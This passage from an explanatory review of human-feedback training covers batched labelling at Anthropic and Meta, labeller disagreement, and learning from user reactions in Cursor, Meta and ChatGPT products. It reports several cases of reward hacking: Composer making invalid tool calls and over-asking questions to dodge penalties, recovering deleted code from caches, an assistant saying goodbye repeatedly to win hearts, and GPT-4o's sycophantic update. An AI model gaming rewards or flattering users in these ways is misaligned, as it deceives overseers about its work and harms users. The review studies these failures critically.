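The online system was also hard to run. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training depended on one another, so a bug in any of them stopped everything. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to find a fault. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, had to adapt its quality checks to return answers quickly. By the time those checks identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers.

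Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labelling in batches would be a better compromise. A team would label one batch, train the policy against a frozen reward model, and then label a new batch from the resulting policy. This would leave time to check the labels and debug each part separately. They noted that existing methods for choosing a batch of queries would apply, but they didn't try any.

### Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta

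Anthropic collected comparisons in batches for a 52-billion-parameter conversational assistant. About once a week for five weeks, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated the models that crowdworkers talked to. Each time, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models, and used those to train new policies. They often gave crowdworkers several policies at once, partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a single policy's responses less varied.

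Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained without the weekly data. But the newer models had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison of two policies, with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each:

- **The first policy's data** all came from the project's original model.
- **The second policy's data** came in equal parts from the original model, from rejection sampling, and from the weekly updated policies. In rejection sampling, the original model typically writes 16 responses and a reward model picks the best.

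Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is the best evidence in these studies that judgements of newer responses are more useful than the same number of judgements of older ones. It doesn't show how much the weekly updates contributed, because they supplied only a third of the second dataset and no run used rejection sampling without them. No run tested a different schedule, such as a single update halfway through. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the workers' quality probably improved, which may also have made the newer labels better.

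Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that offline training gained little from pairs generated by well-trained policies. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs, whereas Bai and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, which then scored new responses throughout PPO.

Meta collected far more data. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 1.4 million comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. Annotators wrote a prompt and compared responses from two variants of the model. Meta used the growing dataset to train five successive versions of the chat model. Before each round of tuning, it gathered new labels on the latest models to keep its reward models accurate.

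Llama 2's chat model improved from version to version. By the third, it beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety according to Meta's own reward models, and the last version won more than 60 per cent of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge. The margin was smaller with human evaluators, who used a different set of about 4,000 prompts. They preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model in 36 per cent of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5 per cent, and called 31.5 per cent ties.

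These results do not isolate the effect of fresh labels. Later batches were larger, with longer conversations and deliberately harder prompts. Meta hired more annotators, and the existing ones became more practised. Meta also changed the optimiser, fine-tuning the model on the best of several sampled responses up to the fourth version and adding PPO after that. It did not report a comparison model that kept training on the early labels.

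Relying only on recent data can make a model worse at some tasks. When Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, it became worse at writing rhyming poems, among other things. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and says this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. Bai and colleagues also kept their old comparisons, so both projects refreshed their data by adding to it, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels for Atari.

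DeepMind tried a smaller version of the cycle in a simulated 3D world. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people asked an agent to build towers and judged its attempts. The researchers ran two rounds, the first with 55,000 episodes, and left open how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

### Delay, shortcuts and disagreement

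Asghari and colleagues update their models after every 64 queries, which a simulated labeller can answer in seconds. Collecting 20,000 labels this way takes about 312 rounds. With human labellers, the experiment would last 13 days without a break if each round took an hour, and six years if each took a week, as at Anthropic and Meta. Larger batches would shorten this, but the team would have to choose more queries at once, before seeing any of their answers.

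Even in a fast system, queries wait to be labelled. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 queries waiting for their labellers and retrained the reward model at least once every 3,000 labels. If they had used a selection rule, it would have ranked many queries using a reward model that had changed by the time the labels arrived.

Human labellers also take shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on TL;DR and 84 per cent on news articles. The policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which are rarely false. A labeller could work fast by relying on a check for copying, and the pressure to return labels quickly made this shortcut hard to detect. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A simulated labeller trained on such preferences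 would learn the same habits. If the same people also judge the final policy, a high win rate may partly reflect their shortcuts.

Labellers' standards can shift during a project. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as labellers got used to the output of the changing policy. Comparisons avoid part of this problem because the labeller judges both responses by the same standard.

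Disagreement is common even among careful people. For two of the tasks, Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people chose the same response out of four:

| Who chose | Sentiment | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

Ziegler and colleagues had designed the tasks and were trying to be consistent, yet they disagreed with one another nearly 40 per cent of the time. One summary might be accurate but leave out the main point, while another includes it but gets a detail wrong, and people weigh such faults differently. More labels would reveal the majority view but wouldn't make the task less ambiguous. The authors suggest asking people to describe or correct a problem instead.

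Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time. With only two options, chance alone gives 50 per cent, so this is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another at a similar rate, but they had more options, which puts them about halfway. The 63 per cent comes from about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were unusually hard.

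Christiano and colleagues built human error into their reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the answer. The predicted probability of a choice therefore stays between 5 and 95 per cent, which limits how much a careless answer to an easy question can distort the estimated scores.

### When the two responses are nearly equal

As a policy improves, its responses become harder to tell apart. In Meta's later batches, annotators rated far more pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure" and far fewer as "significantly better". The accuracy of the helpfulness reward model on Meta's helpfulness test set shows how little could be learned from the closest pairs:

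| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Reward model picks the same response |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their final reward model correctly predicted 74 per cent of choices between the original model's responses, but only 67 per cent of choices between responses from the weekly updated policies. Fresh data can therefore be more relevant but have noisier labels.

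Disagreement among labellers is a problem for selection rules that look for close pairs, such as Zhao and Jun's near-tie rule and the small-margin rule of Ji and colleagues. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response, the majority vote of seven people will match that preference at least 95 per cent of the time. If 55 per cent prefer it, the same reliability takes about 270 people. Singhal and colleagues' experiments don't show this need for extra labels because they used a noise-free simulated labeller, which is as reliable for a gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 5. Zhao and Jun tested their rule on stored preference datasets and synthetic data, but did not have people label the pairs it chose.

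A rule based on ensemble disagreement may avoid the problem, since reward models can disagree about a pair that any person would find easy. Other researchers avoid close pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, argue for pairs that have moderate differences in reward and cover a wide range of responses. They found that comparing responses to different prompts also made labelling more efficient, although people may find it strange to compare a poem with a recipe. Melikidze and colleagues go further and look for large differences. *Llama 2* gives this some support, stating that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, but it describes no experiment that tests the claim.

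How a team handles close answers after collecting them also matters. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a win for each clip. Meta kept weak preferences but trained the reward model to separate the scores less for them than for strong ones. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker gave the weakest available preference. A team that did the same while using a near-tie rule would pay for many labels and then discard them.

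### Recent studies with live answers

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to test active selection with people answering as the system learns, and the clearest examples come from outside language modelling. Research on language models usually avoids the expense of collecting new human labels during training. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on existing human labels and used it to judge each round's new responses, because asking people every time would have cost too much. Stored human answers are a partial substitute, but the one such test discussed earlier, on crowd-sourced labels, found no advantage for active selection over random choice.

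The most direct recent test with people is a robotics study from October 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). The method starts from a person's demonstrations of a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and another person. The demonstrator may carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to the distance from the other person. The system identifies the features that the demonstrations conveyed poorly and treats their weights as unknown. It then chooses pairs of movements by information gain, so the questions concentrate on those features. It also tells the participant which features are uncertain and asks them to focus on those.

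In simulation, the revised starting point beat standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few queries. In the user study, the revised starting point and the explanations each significantly improved how well the system recovered people's preferences, and they worked better together. These results cover how to prepare an active learner and present its questions to people, but they don't show whether selected questions beat random ones. The explanations can also cause errors, because the system interprets answers as if participants ignored every feature it didn't mention, and so will misread anyone who answers according to their overall preference.

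Asghari and colleagues suggest something similar for language models, whose responses they expect to become too complex for people to compare unaided. For example, a person might check an AI-written explanation of why one response is better.

Two studies show how people differ from simulated labellers. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, with each clip's true reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower reward because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect, which a simulator that follows the true reward would never do. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes a tool for decisions with several competing goals, such as planning radiotherapy. Its simulated users adjust their requirements by fixed rules,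 while real users are more flexible and explore more as they gain confidence, so the researchers added a user study. They isolated the benefit of active over random sampling only in simulation.

The missing experiment for language models would have people label both selected and random pairs from the same current policy. At 20,000 labels per method and one minute per label, running each method once would take about 670 hours of labelling. Ziegler and colleagues' runs varied so much that one run of each method probably wouldn't show whether selection helps.

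## Feedback loops in deployed products

A company with a popular product can gather millions of judgements without hiring labellers, because users show what they think of a response by how they react to it. A programmer accepts a suggested line or types something else. Someone chatting with an assistant taps a heart, or complains and asks again. Researchers call these signals implicit feedback. They often use the term for hearts and thumbs-up ratings too, which users give without being asked to compare responses.

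In deployed products, the prompts come from users' ordinary work and conversation rather than from a selection rule, and the policy usually gives each prompt a single response. The company can decide afterwards which records to train on, but it can't find out what users would have thought of responses they never saw.

### What a single reaction leaves out

The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so any effect that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. These effects don't cancel when a user judges a single response. Suppose users accept 60 per cent of suggestions in routine code and 10 per cent in unfamiliar code. A model trained to predict acceptance can do well by recognising routine code, without learning which suggestions are better.

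Most responses also get no reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users gave a heart to about 0.1 per cent of messages from Meta's AI assistant. The other 99.9 per cent must include many answers that people liked, so a missing heart doesn't show that the user disliked the answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this lack of definite negatives as one of two main problems with implicit feedback. The other is selection bias, because the responses that attract reactions aren't a random sample.

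Reactions also depend on how the product displays a response. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test in which the model stayed the same but the editor stopped showing users suggestions they had already ignored. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4 per cent. Treating dismissals purely as judgments of the code would have meant mistaking this drop for a large improvement in the model.

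### When Cursor Tab should suggest nothing

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the user's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions. At the time, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

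Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, while showing one with a 10 per cent chance has an expected reward of -0.15. The best policy shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

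According to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, GitHub Copilot filtered its suggestions with a separate small model. The filter used 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead used a policy-gradient method to train the Tab model itself to produce fewer bad suggestions.

Because basic policy-gradient methods learn from the current policy's output, Cursor had to deploy the new version after each training step and wait for users to react to it. Deploying a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting the next step's data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Although this is a short time, Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests during it, whereas Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 comparisons. Controlled experiments on the generation loop suggest that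 the model generating the data may not need to be refreshed after every step.

Learning from live use also leaves a gap in the data, because when Tab shows no suggestion, Cursor doesn't find out whether the user would have accepted one.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 per cent higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions. Hiding 21 per cent of the old model's suggestions would have raised its accept rate by at most 27 per cent, even if users would have rejected every hidden one. No real filter is that accurate, so the new model probably also wrote some better suggestions. Jackson and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on the same kind of feedback at longer intervals, so the result doesn't show how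 much the two-hour loop contributed.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because people sometimes accept code and then delete it. The Copilot team tracks how many accepted characters users keep after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes.

### Updating Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Each cycle took about five hours:

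1. Users worked with the current checkpoint, and Cursor's software recorded how they responded.
2. Data pipelines turned billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. The training system used the rewards to adjust the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint went through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests showed no significant decline, Cursor deployed the checkpoint and began collecting data from it.

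Composer could already program before it was trained on live user feedback. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of simulated tasks that imitate Cursor sessions. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explains that a model must be good before live training can begin, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback.

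Live training also gets less information from each task. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, points out in the same interview that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at one task, which gives GRPO a group of scores to compare. A real request produces only one attempt, so a failure may mean that the policy did badly or that the task was hard. Averaging over very large batches reduces this noise. Processors also sit idle while the system waits for users.

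Cassano expected the cycle to lengthen as agents took on longer tasks. At the time, users usually reacted to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. If an agent works alone for several hours, the user has nothing finished to judge until the end.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the codebase, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3 per cent faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The speed gain makes the other results harder to interpret, since users may complain less simply because they wait less.

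### Two exploits that Composer learned

Composer learned two ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor's training system initially discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20 per cent chance of success. A genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call in effect earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem. Tab's policy can also avoid a negative expected reward, by showing nothing and earning zero, but Cursor wanted it to do so.

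The other exploit was asking clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop by monitoring the editing rate, and changed the reward function to stabilise that rate.

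Such an exploit can look like an improvement to a team that tracks only the share of edits users keep. For example, a product might receive 80 easy requests, on which users keep 90 per cent of edits, and 20 risky ones, on which they keep 40 per cent. If the policy edits all 100, users keep 80 per cent of its edits. If it asks a question instead of editing on every risky request, the share rises to 90 per cent, but the number of edits kept falls from 80 to 72.

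### Whether a fast loop exposes exploits

Cursor argues that live training makes exploits easier to catch. In a simulation, a policy that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't done, so each exploit reveals a problem in the training system.

This works only if users' dissatisfaction reaches the people or programs that can act on it. In the first exploit, the training system threw away the relevant examples. In the second, the reward did not penalize unnecessary questions, and only separate monitoring revealed the problem. Monitoring can also work without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two exploits from simulated training, in which the model had to rebuild features deleted from a codebase. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party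 library's interface. Cursor found both with AI monitoring tools.

A fast loop also trains on an exploit sooner. At five hours a cycle, a team deploys about 33 checkpoints in a week. If each one lowered the editing rate by 1 per cent, a test that compared it only with the previous checkpoint might detect nothing, yet after 33 checkpoints the rate would be down by 28 per cent. A fast loop can deliver a correction just as quickly, but until someone finds the problem, the speed makes it worse. Comparing each checkpoint with a much older one, as well as with the previous one, would help to catch gradual changes.

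### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues' work at Meta shows that live users may reward an exploit instead of exposing it. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained three versions of an assistant, combining this model with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
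|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

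The version with the most visible exploit would have won on the A/B test alone. Han and colleagues recognised the exploit by reading conversations. The 28 per cent gain is small in absolute terms, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7 per cent gain has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 19 per cent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many.

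Before this training, the reward model had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. But none of those versions had trained directly on hearts, so this test couldn't reveal overoptimisation.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

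The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such ratings can favour agreeable responses. It believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI's early assessment doesn't establish that they were the only cause.

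Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 1 point and raises each of two new rewards by 2 points. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and one new reward has a weight of 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. If both new rewards have a weight of 0.2, the main reward's weight falls to 0.6, and flattery raises the total by 0.2 points. Testing each new reward separately would not reveal this reversal. These weights are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.

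OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- **Offline tests** generally gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** suggested that users liked the model. The measures OpenAI uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they partly repeated the signal that the model had trained on.
- **Expert testers** said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

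In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy flattery in the moment and be worse off for it later, but a rating given seconds after a response can't show that later harm. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and treat it as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B results are good.

The case partly supports Cursor's argument, because wider use revealed within days what the tests had missed. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could encounter the behaviour before OpenAI withdrew it. The case also shows that training on user reactions can go wrong even when the loop is slow, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

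### Taking prompts from users and judgements from others

Some teams use conversations or editing sessions from their products but rely mainly on other judges for the reward. The Copilot team uses a language model to grade suggestions during reinforcement learning, and user behaviour to evaluate the finished model. This avoids training directly on clicks, but internal testers still found an error that neither the benchmarks nor the online experiments had caught. The model sometimes put correct code a line or more away from where it belonged. The team then built a small test set from such failures.

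Meta took a similar approach with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. Trained annotators supplied the comparisons for the main reward model, many based on recent conversations with users. Meta also trained models to predict thumbs-up ratings and whether a user would continue the conversation. It judged these models unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate responses for supervised training. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a friendly goodbye, or to a final answer but not to the useful question that came before it. The predictions also depended too much on the type of conversation and on how happy the user already seemed.

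Annotators' judgements didn't prevent overoptimisation either. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7 per cent according to one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. This limit is a rule of thumb based on a few releases, in which successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of comparisons.

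Deployment also creates a feedback loop through the prompts. A chat prompt includes the earlier conversation, and a policy tends to copy the style of its own previous replies. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. A habit in one version can enter the next version's training through the conversation history, even if it isn't rewarded.

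### Fresh labels and fresh prompts at Meta

Meta's annotation batches offer rare evidence on how well a reward model predicts newer human judgements. The table shows how often successive reward models agreed with annotators who judged the final responses in stored conversations:

| Reward model's latest data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
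| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was much less accurate on the next batch than on those it had trained on, and adding the new batch to its training data restored its accuracy. However, the September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. If a steadily changing policy were the main cause, the September model's accuracy should have kept falling. Each batch probably had features, such as its mix of prompts, that a reward model could learn only from that batch. New labels helped to predict new judgements, but the table doesn't show how much they improved the policy.

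Nie and colleagues also ran separate A/B tests of fresher prompts and of the optimiser. The prompt test compared two policies trained from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier models. The fresher prompts raised engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use the product, by 1.6 per cent, and engagement depth, which measures how much active users do, by 10.6 per cent. In the optimiser test, GRPO raised breadth by 1.52 per cent compared with online DPO.

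The two choices therefore affected breadth about equally. No depth figure is available for the optimiser, and neither result comes with a margin of error. Both policies in the first test also generated new responses during training, so only the age of the prompts differed. The goodbyes and the flattery also show that engagement isn't the same as benefit to users.

None of these companies has published a test that varies the speed of a live loop while keeping the optimiser fixed. Cursor, for example, could compare its five-hour cycle with a weekly one, using the same reward and the same amount of user data. For now, the evidence for fast loops in products comes from companies' accounts of their own systems. The companies choose which results to publish, and they can report only the exploits they have found.
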